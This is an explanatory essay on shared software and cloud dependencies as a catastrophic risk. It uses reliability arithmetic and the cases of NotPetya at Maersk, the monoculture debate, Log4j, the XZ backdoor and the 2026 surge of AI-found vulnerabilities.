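# Digital infrastructure failure as a catastrophic risk: shared software, shared cloud services and cascading outages

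## What shared dependencies are and how they could cause a catastrophe

A shared dependency is a component, supplier or network that many otherwise separate services need in order to work. Electricity has been one for a century. Over the past few decades, hospitals, banks, airlines and governments have also come to run the same few operating systems, reuse the same free code, rent computers from the same few cloud companies and send their data through the same cables. Sharing these things is cheap and usually more reliable than what came before, but it allows one fault to stop services that have nothing else in common. This problem is usually called concentration risk.

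Some researchers and UN bodies think such a fault could grow into a global catastrophe, and some discuss the danger alongside the argument that advanced AI threatens human existence. *When digital systems fail* (2026) treats a large, escalating failure of digital systems, or "digital pandemic", as a plausible event for which governments have not prepared. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, published the report with the UN's disaster-risk office and the Paris university Sciences Po. Whether that assessment is right depends largely on how the systems fit together, and a single small purchase can illustrate most of the parts.

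### The layers beneath a card payment

A customer in a pharmacy taps a card on the payment terminal. The terminal is a small computer and, like the till beside it, has an operating system, the program that controls the hardware and runs all the other programs. The payment program has to encrypt the card details before it sends them, and its programmers almost certainly took the encryption code from a software library, a package of ready-made code that thousands of unrelated programs may also contain. From time to time the maker's update service installs new versions of all this software over the internet, usually without anyone in the shop noticing.

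The terminal now has to reach the company that processes the payment. It stores that company's name, but network equipment uses numerical addresses, so the terminal first looks up the address in the domain name system, or DNS. In *Why cloud service outages ripple across the internet*, Jacobson, a cybersecurity researcher at Iowa State University, compares DNS to a phone book. When it fails, nobody can find the computers at the other end, even if they are running normally. Jacobson argues that over the past decade DNS has consolidated into a small number of global platforms, as have login checks, email and protection against attacks.

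The payment request leaves the shop by a broadband line and may cross a sea. Submarine cables carry more than 99 per cent of international internet traffic, according to ITU. The request then reaches a data centre, which often belongs to a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power and storage) rather than to the payment processor. From there it passes through the card network to the customer's bank, which checks the account and returns an approval, all within a second or two. Every machine along the way needs electricity, which is why ITU puts the power grid underneath all the other layers. Some terminals can approve small sums offline and settle them later, so the shop can keep taking small card payments during a short interruption, but in a long one it can take only cash.

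The pharmacist chose very little of this. A careful owner with two shops might get terminals from rival suppliers and open accounts at different banks, and still find that both suppliers rent from the same cloud provider or use the same encryption library, which would not be listed in either contract.

### How failures come to happen together

A monoculture is a population of computers or services so alike that one fault or attack affects most of them. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of genetically identical plants. A monoculture can exist for years without causing harm because the shared weakness is often a latent defect, which is a fault that has no effect until particular conditions occur.

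Correlated failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Monoculture is one cause, but a heatwave can also knock out the cooling in several data centres that have no equipment in common. In a cascading failure, the loss of one part overloads or disables others. If a bad update disables every terminal of one make at the same time, the failures are correlated but not cascading, because no terminal caused another to fail. A cascade occurs if a data centre shuts down, its traffic moves to a second one, and the second collapses under the load, even if the two run entirely different software. The two kinds of failure require different prevention. Using different makes of terminal protects against the bad update, whereas the second data centre needed spare capacity or a way of refusing the extra traffic.

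*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) borrows an analogy to explain how connection changes risk. If 100 ladders leaning against a wall are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. A low average number of falls can therefore obscure the risk that all 100 fall together.

If 1,000 services each have a probability of 0.001 of failing on a given day, the expected number of failures that day is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, regardless of how the services depend on one another. If they fail independently, the variance is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.999, so the standard deviation, which measures spread around the average, is about 1. In that case, no services fail on roughly 37 per cent of days, exactly one fails on another 37 per cent, and ten or more fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years.

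Now suppose all 1,000 services depend on one component that fails with probability 0.001 on any day. The number of service failures each day is then either 0 or 1,000. The expected number is still 1, but the variance is 1,000² × 0.001 × 0.999 = 999, and the standard deviation is about 32. All the services fail together about once every three years and work the rest of the time. Each service is as reliable as before, so a customer looking at a single supplier's record could not tell whether the services share a component.

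Most real systems lie somewhere in between. If every pair of services has a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes np(1−p)[1+(n−1)ρ]. A correlation of only 0.01, which would be very hard to detect by watching any two services, raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 3.3, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 10. This spread matters because harm can grow faster than the number of failures. If one pharmacy cannot take payments, its customers can walk to another, but they may have nowhere else to go if a thousand pharmacies fail at once.

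The obvious protection is a backup, and here a different calculation applies. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define common-cause failures as multiple failures with a shared cause, and warn that these can defeat redundancy, the practice of keeping spare copies. The nuclear industry led the work on the problem, starting with an American reactor safety study of 1975. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, divides the failures of each copy into a fraction β whose causes strike every copy at once and a remainder, 1−β, whose causes are peculiar to that copy. If each copy fails with probability p, a duplicated system fails with a probability of approximately

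βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or just over one in 10,000. If failures were independent, the probability would be p², or one in a million. Both copies therefore fail together about 100 times as often as a designer who assumed independence would expect. Almost all of the total comes from the first term, which extra copies do not reduce, so adding a third copy lowers it by less than 1 per cent. The gap widens with more copies. Ten independent copies that each fail with probability 0.01 would all fail together with probability 10⁻²⁰. If just 1 per cent of failures have a common cause, the probability is 10⁻⁴.

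The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from operating records, but comparable records for software are scarce. β is likely to be high for software because two servers running the same program contain the same defects, and an input that crashes one will usually crash the other. For such faults, β is close to 1 and the second server adds almost no protection.

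### From one fault to a catastrophe in five steps

These calculations cover only how many services stop. The argument for catastrophe also depends on how far the disruption then spreads and how long it lasts. The combined claims of the UN bodies and the researchers form an argument with five steps.

1. Many essential services rely on the same few components. Jacobson attributes this to ordinary economics: outsourcing to a large provider makes sense for each customer, whatever it does to the whole. Arnscheidt and colleagues see the same pattern well beyond computing, for instance in the world's reliance on a few staple grains, and count the loss of diversity among the main reasons why the world has become more vulnerable to large shocks.

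2. A fault in one component stops many services at once. In 2021 a fire at a data centre of the French cloud company OVHcloud in Strasbourg disrupted about 3.6 million websites, by ITU's count. The owners of those websites had little in common except the building.

3. The stoppage spreads to systems that did not use the component. The idea is an old one in the study of infrastructure. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, argued from cases such as the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite that trouble in one infrastructure reaches others both directly and indirectly. In a heatwave scenario that ITU invented to show the mechanism, a cloud provider shuts down an overheated region and sends its traffic north, where it clogs international links for people who were never its customers.

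4. Repair is slow because the repair tools need what has failed. Large services have a control plane, the systems that configure, direct and repair the service, as distinct from those that do its work. If the control plane depends on the broken part, engineers lose the means of mending it. Jacobson describes a humbler version. Companies reset passwords and coordinate their response to emergencies by email, so when a big email provider goes down they struggle to recover their accounts as well as to communicate.

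5. The outage lasts long enough to threaten lives across the world. By this stage hospitals have lost patient records for more than an afternoon, generators are short of fuel, and shops cannot order or sell food and medicine. Staff would have to fall back on paper and telephone, and ITU argues that in many sectors the skills for doing so have disappeared or go untested.

The following sections compare failures against these five steps. The more steps a failure shows, the more it supports the argument. A slow repair alone doesn't show the fourth step, because repairs can be slow for other reasons. When an undersea eruption broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, the country lost its connection for five weeks, and the nearest repair ship was more than 4,200 kilometres away. The outage was serious for Tonga, but the ship did not depend on Tonga's internet to sail.

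The figures for the third step need the most caution. ITU reports that up to 89 per cent of the digital disruption caused by natural hazards comes from knock-on effects rather than the initial damage. The research behind that figure concerns storms and floods, which bring down power lines and block roads as well as cutting data links. A faulty update does not damage roads or power lines, so there is no good reason to expect knock-on effects to account for the same share of the disruption it causes.

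A catastrophe of this kind requires all five steps, so its probability is the probability of the first multiplied by that of each later step given the ones before it. Evidence for the first two steps is easy to find but does little to support the fifth. A sceptic can add that each short outage gives engineers a chance to find and remove a weakness before it causes a long one. But the example of the 1,000 services shows why a run of good years is weak evidence of safety, since services that all depend on one component would also go long periods without trouble until that component failed. Neither consideration seems to me to settle the matter in general.

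### How large a catastrophe has to be

The word "catastrophe" has a fairly specific meaning in this literature, with a high threshold. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) use "global catastrophic risk" loosely for a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An event that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would not qualify, while one that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would, even if some region of the world escaped. They deliberately leave the range in between vague.

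Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) use the death of 10 per cent of humanity as a rough anchor. Today that means more than 800 million people, about eighty times the number of deaths that is enough for Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). The choice of threshold matters a great deal for outages, which destroy income far more readily than they kill people. An outage that did ten trillion dollars of damage, roughly what the world economy produces in a month, but killed few people would be a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's figures and fall far short of Arnscheidt and colleagues' anchor.

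Ordinary outages fall far below either threshold. According to figures Jacobson cites from the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, more than half of major outages cost over $100,000 and about one in five cost over $1 million. Bostrom and Cirkovic regard even $10 billion, 10,000 times that higher figure, as too small to count. Deaths are harder to count because outages mostly kill indirectly, through a late ambulance or a missed treatment, and these deaths may only show up later in mortality statistics.

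An existential risk is even more severe. Bostrom and Cirkovic define it as the risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out, or that its condition will become permanently and drastically worse than it could have been. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves compares rival definitions, some based on the loss of humanity's potential and others on a loss of expected value (the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability). Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term because applying it requires judging how bad other outcomes are compared with extinction.

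Under the 2008 definition, a failure of digital infrastructure would be existential only if it set off something from which the survivors could never recover, such as a permanent collapse of the societies that know how to make the equipment. People can rebuild networks, so even an outage that killed millions would not qualify if the survivors could recover what they lost. A definition based on expected value might be somewhat easier to meet, since a collapse that left recovery possible but unlikely could count.

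## NotPetya and the warning about software monoculture

Security specialists worried about shared operating systems long before they worried about shared clouds. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft had become a threat to national security because almost everyone used its software. It cited two estimates of Windows' share of the personal computer market, 94 and 97 per cent. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had pressed regulators to act against Microsoft, published the paper but said its seven authors had reached their conclusions independently. Dan Geer, the lead author, afterwards lost his job at the security firm @Stake (eWeek, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006).

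### A field of identical computers

Geer and colleagues thought that only two kinds of attack could endanger a whole society. One is an attack on something unique and indispensable, such as air traffic control, but these targets are few and a government can afford to guard them. The other is an attack that spreads by itself from machine to machine. In an exchange with Dave Aucsmith, *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003), Geer compared this to an epidemic, because each infected computer attacks others. Two recent worms (programs that copy themselves across a network) had hit millions of Windows computers. They spread quickly because nearly every machine they reached had the same flaws.

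Spare computers give no protection if the attack can also reach them, which is the common-cause problem again. Geer and colleagues therefore recommended software diversity, as a farmer might plant more than one crop. Geer added that identical computers need ever more work from administrators to keep them safe, just as a one-crop field needs ever more fertiliser and pesticide.

The paper also criticized the quality of Microsoft's software. Microsoft tied its programs closely together, which made them hard for customers to replace and, the paper argued, hard for anyone to understand. It estimated that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. This figure came from a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, and Windows had four to six times as much code. Nobody had counted the actual flaws. The case against monoculture doesn't depend on the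 estimate, because a single flaw can affect everyone who uses the same software.

The paper proposed that Microsoft publish the specifications other firms needed to build compatible products, and offer its Office programs on rival systems. It argued against breaking the company in two, because that would only leave two monopolies. It also proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in any critical industry or government.

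### When an infection spreads

Popular software suffers more from malicious programs for two reasons, according to Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy. More attackers aim at it, and each attempt to infect another machine is more likely to succeed. Simple arithmetic shows how much the second reason matters. An infection grows if each infected machine infects more than one other on average, and dies out if it infects fewer. For machines that meet at random, the average is approximately

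R = c × s × v

where c is the number of other machines that an infected one tries to enter before somebody stops it, s is the share of all machines that run the targeted software, and v is the fraction of those that still have the flaw.

Suppose c is 5 and nobody has repaired the flaw, so v is 1. In the standard epidemic model, an outbreak that takes hold eventually infects a fraction z of the vulnerable machines, where z = 1 − e^(−Rz). The share of all machines infected is z times s.

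| Share running the targeted software | R | Share of all machines eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.75 | 94% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 45% |
| 25% | 1.25 | 9% |
| 15% | 0.75 | almost none |

Geer and colleagues claimed that a 50 per cent limit would make the risk of monoculture moot. On these numbers, the limit would halve the damage, but the infection would still spread. Stopping it would require each system's share to be below 20 per cent, which means at least six operating systems with no flaws in common. Bradner (2004) thought it almost impossible to find more than three for personal computers, and called the talk of monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". If a faster worm made each infected machine try 100 others, each system's share would have to be below 1 per cent.

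Repairing flaws lowers R, as diversity does. With a 95 per cent share and c still at 5, R falls to 0.95 if four in five machines have the fix. But many owners don't install it. A fix for the flaw that the Slammer worm used had existed for six months when the worm struck. Geer and colleagues observed that operators of critical systems are often the most reluctant to change software that works.

### NotPetya inside a company

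On 27 June 2017 an attack on Ukraine tested the argument. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how Russian military intelligence hid malicious code in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms widely used to report their taxes. *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (Meyer, 2018) reported that the American and British governments had publicly blamed Russia. The malicious program, NotPetya, demanded a ransom, but its makers had built it to destroy data and had kept no means of restoring it.

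NotPetya spread through company networks without human help, and only between Windows machines. One method used a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. The other used administrators' passwords that NotPetya collected from infected machines, so it could also enter machines with the fix. In the formula, the stolen passwords pushed v back towards 1.

The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a server in Ukraine. Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019) reports the account of the attack that Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief, gave at a conference. The day before the attack, an administrator with rights over the whole network had logged on to that server. NotPetya found the credentials and reached 55,000 users' machines within seven minutes. It destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 of Maersk's 6,200 servers. In a later talk, reported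 in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), Banks said that only eight of 3,492 computers in Copenhagen still worked.

Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes and main data storage were unaffected. This is the best evidence in the episode for Geer's view, since the company had backups to recover from only because some of its equipment was different from the rest.

Even so, recovery nearly failed. Maersk controlled access to its network through a directory, a database of every user and machine. According to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History*, NotPetya corrupted all but one of the roughly 150 servers that held the directory, and the company had no separate backup. The last server survived because a power cut had taken it offline. The Cipher Brief and many popular retellings place it in Ghana, but Banks says it was in Lagos, Nigeria, as does Maersk's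 later security chief in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. A company jet collected the server's hard drive, which Banks thinks saved as much as four weeks. Keeping about 150 copies had given Maersk almost no protection because the same attack could corrupt every copy that was online.

How long Maersk took to rebuild depends on what counts as rebuilt. Its chairman said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days (ITPro, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). Deloitte, a consultancy that helped, says in its *UK Impact Report* that the core systems took five weeks, and Banks says the business needed three months to recover fully. The cost is less certain. Maersk estimated it at $250 million to $300 million that November, according to *World's biggest shipping company counts cost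 of cyberattack* (2017), but eight years later Banks put it at $700 million, excluding lost revenue.

### How far the damage went

NotPetya could hurt Maersk's customers even if they did not run M.E.Doc or Windows. Crosignani and colleagues identified eight large listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, including the drug maker Merck, which could not deliver some vaccines, and a European subsidiary of FedEx. Together they reported losing about $1.8 billion. The researchers then compared how profits changed after the attack at these companies' customers and at similar firms that did not buy from them. By a conservative estimate, the customers lost $7.3 billion, about four times as much as the eight companies.

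This is unusually direct evidence for the third of the five steps, in which a stoppage spreads to organisations that did not use the failed component. But the study found no significant losses among the customers' own customers, or among the suppliers of the companies hit. Losses were concentrated in customers with few alternative suppliers. Many of these customers borrowed to get through, without cutting jobs or investment. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021), a summary by the same three economists, points out that this was possible because the attack had spared the banks that lent to them. The estimates leave out firms in Ukraine, where the attack did most harm, as well as hospitals and government agencies.

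Maersk experienced the fourth step, in which repair depends on the systems that have failed. Its internet telephones were dead, and the index to its backups was on an infected server. But almost everything outside the company still worked. Maersk brought in 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM, and used those firms' networks and Microsoft's to send clean software to its offices. Staff organised themselves over WhatsApp. Repair would have been much harder if the fault had also disabled the firms and services that Maersk relied on for help.

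In the meantime, shipping volume fell by only about 20 per cent, and staff handled the rest by hand. Banks says 95 per cent of containers arrived on time, because port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks and file the customs papers later. The ITU's worry that people can no longer work without computers may be right for other sectors, but Maersk managed for a few weeks with other people's goodwill.

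NotPetya therefore falls well short of the fifth step. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, according to *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk*. That is a thousandth of the loss that Bostrom and Cirkovic would count as a global catastrophe.

It is harder to say how much of the damage monoculture caused. Offices all over the world ran Windows, yet the attack mostly struck companies with some connection to Ukraine. Network boundaries affected its spread between companies more than the market share of Windows did. Within companies, shared passwords mattered as much as shared flaws. Some protections do not require a second operating system. Banks guesses that Maersk would have lost 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000 if it had granted administrators their powers only for limited tasks. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems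 were not fully integrated, according to Crosignani and colleagues.

### What diversity costs

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, had changed his mind about much of it by 2010. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still considered monocultures dangerous but found three faults in the report's analysis. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their settings, firewalls and updates far more than genetically identical potatoes differ from one another, which helps explain why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, running two systems costs more and requires more expertise, and he thought one system run by experts was far safer than two run by administrators who know neither well. Third, two or three systems provide little of the diversity that protects a wild population, and they give an attacker,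 who needs only one way in, more ways to choose from.

The last objection holds for an attacker who wants to steal a secret, because a second operating system gives them another set of flaws to exploit. But to stop the whole network, an attacker needs a flaw in both systems. This kind of attacker matters more for the risk of mass outages, so diversity helps reduce that risk.

Aucsmith made the economic case for monoculture with the example of an airline, which standardises its aircraft to save money on maintenance and spares rather than buying many types in case a design defect grounds one. That seems right for a single airline, but passengers are protected from a general grounding only if other airlines fly something else. Similarly, customers of NotPetya's victims lost less if they could turn to another supplier. This protection does not require any one firm to run two systems, but the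 alternative supplier must be free of the same weakness, which a buyer usually cannot check.

The US Air Force decided to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers, and experts at a 2007 workshop considered the risk. Fred Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008) reports their findings. Mistakes in how people set up computers appeared to be the most common weakness, and using one carefully prepared configuration would remove many of them. But the same uniformity would make flaws in the software itself more dangerous. The report classed attacks that exploit trust between machines separately, and NotPetya's use of administrators' passwords belongs in that class.

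For flaws in the software, the workshop recommended automated diversity, in which a computer randomly rearranges a program's layout in memory without changing what the program does. An attack that relies on one layout then usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it, though the workshop report acknowledges that a crash is still an outage. Microsoft had already built a version of this into Windows Vista, and Geer told eWeek that he felt "total vindication". The method keeps the convenience of a single product and can slow a worm considerably, but it does little about ordinary programming mistakes, because every rearranged copy carries out the same wrong instruction.

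### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Protecting against ordinary mistakes calls for programs written by different people. Engineers have long considered running several such versions side by side and accepting the majority's answer, a method called N-version programming. It depends on the versions containing different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this by asking students at two universities to write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students produced 27 versions without discussing the work with each other. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all of them on the same million randomly generated cases.

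Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded in more than 99 per cent of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 cases with multiple failures. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

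The programmers made the same mistakes without copying each other. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people tend to make mistakes in the same places. Versions written at different universities also shared faults, so working far apart did not prevent them.

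The published counts give a mixed picture of whether diversity works, although people sometimes cite the result as proof that it does not. An average version failed in about 702 of the million cases. An average pair failed together in about 13 cases, compared with about 0.36 if failures had been independent. Joint failures were therefore about 36 times as frequent as they would have been under independence, but still about 54 times less frequent than failures of a single version. In the beta-factor model, β was about 0.02 rather than close to 1.

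One experiment with programs of at most about a thousand lines cannot settle what happens in an operating system with millions. Knight and Leveson expressed a similar reservation, and concluded only that N-version programming might work less well than expected. Supporters of the method still attacked the study, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. For decades, cost mostly confined the method to aircraft, railways and other safety-critical systems. Language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are trying many versions again, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. Versions all written by one model would probably share mistakes.

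### Where the two sides stand

Geer has not changed his mind. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped Windows computers around the world in July 2024, Geer (2024) wrote in *It Is Time to Act* that "we've known for 20 years it was coming". But his criticism has become broader. In The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*, he calls dependence "the wellspring of risk", which would apply to any supplier that enough people rely on. By contrast, Schneier argued in 2010 that protecting the infrastructure we have matters more than diversifying it, and the security consultant Andrew Plato defended standardisation in *Software Monocultures* even after the CrowdStrike failure.

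Both sides accept that identical machines share flaws, and disagree mainly about whether buying different software is the best remedy. Geer's critics have the stronger argument about worms in most organisations. Prompt patching, divided networks and fewer administrator passwords are cheaper than a second operating system and would have spared Maersk most of its losses. Those defences do much less against a mistake in a supplier's own update, because customers have already agreed to install it. Geer's case for diversity is stronger for such mistakes, although a supplier can also limit the damage by sending the update to a few machines first.

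## Flaws in open-source components that most software contains: Log4j and XZ

Maersk knew that its offices ran Windows, but most programs also contain components that their owners never chose and may never have heard of. Much of this code is open source, meaning that anyone may read, change and use it for free. Programmers download it as packages from public registries. Most packages need other packages to work, and the installation tool automatically downloads those and any packages they need in turn.

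Programmers call the result a dependency tree. One branch of a real tree looks like this:

- OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to distant servers
  - libsystemd, which reports to the operating system that a program has started
    - liblzma, which compresses data and belongs to a package called XZ

OpenSSH does not use liblzma directly. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that Debian and several other Linux distributions (versions of the free operating system) had altered OpenSSH to work with libsystemd, which needs liblzma. Someone who read OpenSSH's own list of components would not have found liblzma there, and a hospital that runs OpenSSH on its servers has even less reason to know about it.

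Most dependency trees are much wider than this. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) examined 500 popular projects across ten programming ecosystems. The Java projects listed an average of 5.4 packages each, and these brought in another 74.9. In one example, eight listed packages grew to 127. Java was the extreme case. Python projects listed an average of 4.2 packages, which brought in only 6.1 more.

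### How much depends on a few packages

The open-source catalogue ecosyste.ms lists 12.1 million packages, but a tiny fraction of them supports most of the rest. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) uses a model of 718,750 Python packages to calculate the effect that better or worse upkeep of each package would have on all the packages that rely on it. About 719 packages, or 0.1 per cent, accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the total effect. The model measures the effects of upkeep rather than outages, so 80 per cent is not the share of Python programs that would stop if those packages failed.

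Many packages also depend on a single maintainer, the person who looks after a project and decides what goes into it. Josh Bressers, who hosts a podcast on open-source security, found that about 7 million of 11.8 million projects had one maintainer, and the number was unknown for another 4 million (Bressers, 2025). About half of the 13,000 most downloaded packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, also had one maintainer, though this was rare among the ten packages with more than a billion downloads a month. In a survey that Resilient Cyber cites, 60 per cent of maintainers were unpaid, and 61 per cent of those worked alone.

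### Log4j: a quick fix and a long search

Log4j is a free Java component that records what a program does. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. In 2013 they accepted an outside contributor's feature, which had a flaw that could let a stranger take control of a computer. The flaw went unnoticed until November 2021, when an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it to Apache.

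The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) is the fullest account. The Board, which the US government created to investigate serious incidents, found that developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages and millions of systems. Apache released a corrected version 16 days after the engineer's report, but news of the flaw had leaked the day before. Five days after the leak, the network company Cloudflare was detecting 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw.

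Finding all the copies of Log4j was much harder than fixing the code. Apache had no list of users to warn, since anyone can download Log4j without giving a name. Log4j was often buried inside other components, where it was hard to detect with common scanning methods. Many organisations had to wait for their suppliers to check each product. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used software bills of materials, which list the components in a product and should in theory make the search easy. None reported that the lists had helped them find Log4j, and some lists did not give version numbers.

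Researchers soon found more flaws, so Apache released three further fixes before the end of December and many people had to update again. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, about sixteen years of work for one person. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps "a decade or longer".

When the Board reported in July 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. The Board gave no firm explanation for this and stressed that the evidence was poor, because many organisations did not record such attacks and few had to report them. Part of the reason is probably that thousands of specialists worked through weekends and the Christmas holidays to fix the flaw.

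The kind of flaw probably mattered too. A flaw that lets intruders in does not stop a service by itself; someone has to break in and do damage. Criminals used the Log4j flaw to install ransomware and mine cryptocurrency, but one victim at a time. Some owners also switched systems off until they could update them. Log4j is therefore strong evidence for the first of the five steps, reliance on the same component, but not for the second, in which one fault stops many services at once.

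### XZ: a backdoor that took two years

The Log4j flaw was an accident, but someone put a flaw into XZ on purpose. XZ is the package at the bottom of the tree above, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it in his spare time. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins with a harmless improvement that someone using the name Jia Tan sent in October 2021. Tan then sent more. In spring 2022, people with no other known presence online began complaining that Collin was too slow and pressing him to hand over the project. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". The complainers were probably fake identities created to help Tan.

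It worked, and by the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly. Tan first published a new version of XZ in March 2023. In February 2024 Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in.

The backdoor reached Debian's testing edition, the beta of Fedora 40 and openSUSE Tumbleweed, a distribution that takes new software continuously. Tan wrote to a Fedora developer to get the new version adopted, and on 28 March asked Ubuntu, another popular distribution, to take it. That same day Andres Freund, a software developer who says he is not a security researcher, privately warned Debian about the backdoor. He had found it after investigating why logins on a test system were using too much computing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

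Fedora and Ubuntu both had new versions due in April, so the backdoor was only weeks from ordinary release. It would not have reached every server that quickly, because many organisations wait months or years to upgrade. Distributions that had not altered OpenSSH, such as Arch Linux, were not exposed to this attack. Another programmer had proposed removing liblzma from libsystemd to reduce the number of dependencies. The systemd developers accepted the change on 5 March, and it would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it. The timeline mentions speculation that this made the attacker hurry.

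Nobody has established who Tan was or what the backdoor was for. Corbet (2024), in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, thinks it reasonable to suspect a state. An intelligence agency that had worked for two years to gain this access would probably have used it sparingly, since every use risks discovery. But an attacker with the same access could have disabled large numbers of servers at once. XZ therefore supports the second step in a way that Log4j does not, though only by showing what an attacker might have done.

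### AI finds flaws faster than people can check them

Searching shared code for flaws used to take a lot of skilled human time. AI tools have greatly reduced that time, and the change affected open-source projects in 2026. One of them is curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. It received 181 reports of bugs or vulnerabilities in 2025, about as many as in the previous two years combined, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). Curl's chief maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had six other volunteers to help.

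Many of the early AI reports were worthless, and some described code that did not exist. The worthless reports largely disappeared after curl stopped paying rewards in early 2026. The total number of reports still rose, and the share that proved to be real vulnerabilities passed its 2024 level (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026). In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities that year.

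Other projects saw similar increases. The encryption library OpenSSL went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The security team for Linux's core used to receive two or three reports a week and now receives five to ten a day, according to the newsletter FAUN.dev. AI laboratories are also searching for flaws themselves. The Atlantic Council (2026) cites Anthropic's report that one of its models had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

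The number of reports overstates the number of flaws, because people using the same tools often report the same thing. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, worked with Microsoft to reduce thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Some reports are accurate about the code but wrong about the danger. CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports cloud software, points out that a supposed flaw may not be a vulnerability if an attacker would already need full control of the computer to use it.

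This sorting is now the main bottleneck, at least for curl. Stenberg (2026) told a technical meeting in October that the team usually fixes a vulnerability quickly once it is confirmed (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*). But deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability takes hours to days, and few reports come with a fix. If each of OpenSSL's 70 monthly messages took one working day, they would occupy more than three people full-time. AI can also write fixes, but about half of them did not work in a study that co-author Keith Hoodlet discusses in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026). Fixes are therefore falling behind discoveries, and the gap is likely to be worst for packages with a single maintainer.

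Attackers can use the same tools. Open-source projects often write their fixes in public, and Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such clues into a working attack before most users have the corrected version, as summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Apache's fix for Log4j was publicly visible from 29 November 2021, eleven days before the release, which would be a very long time for attackers with today's AI agents.

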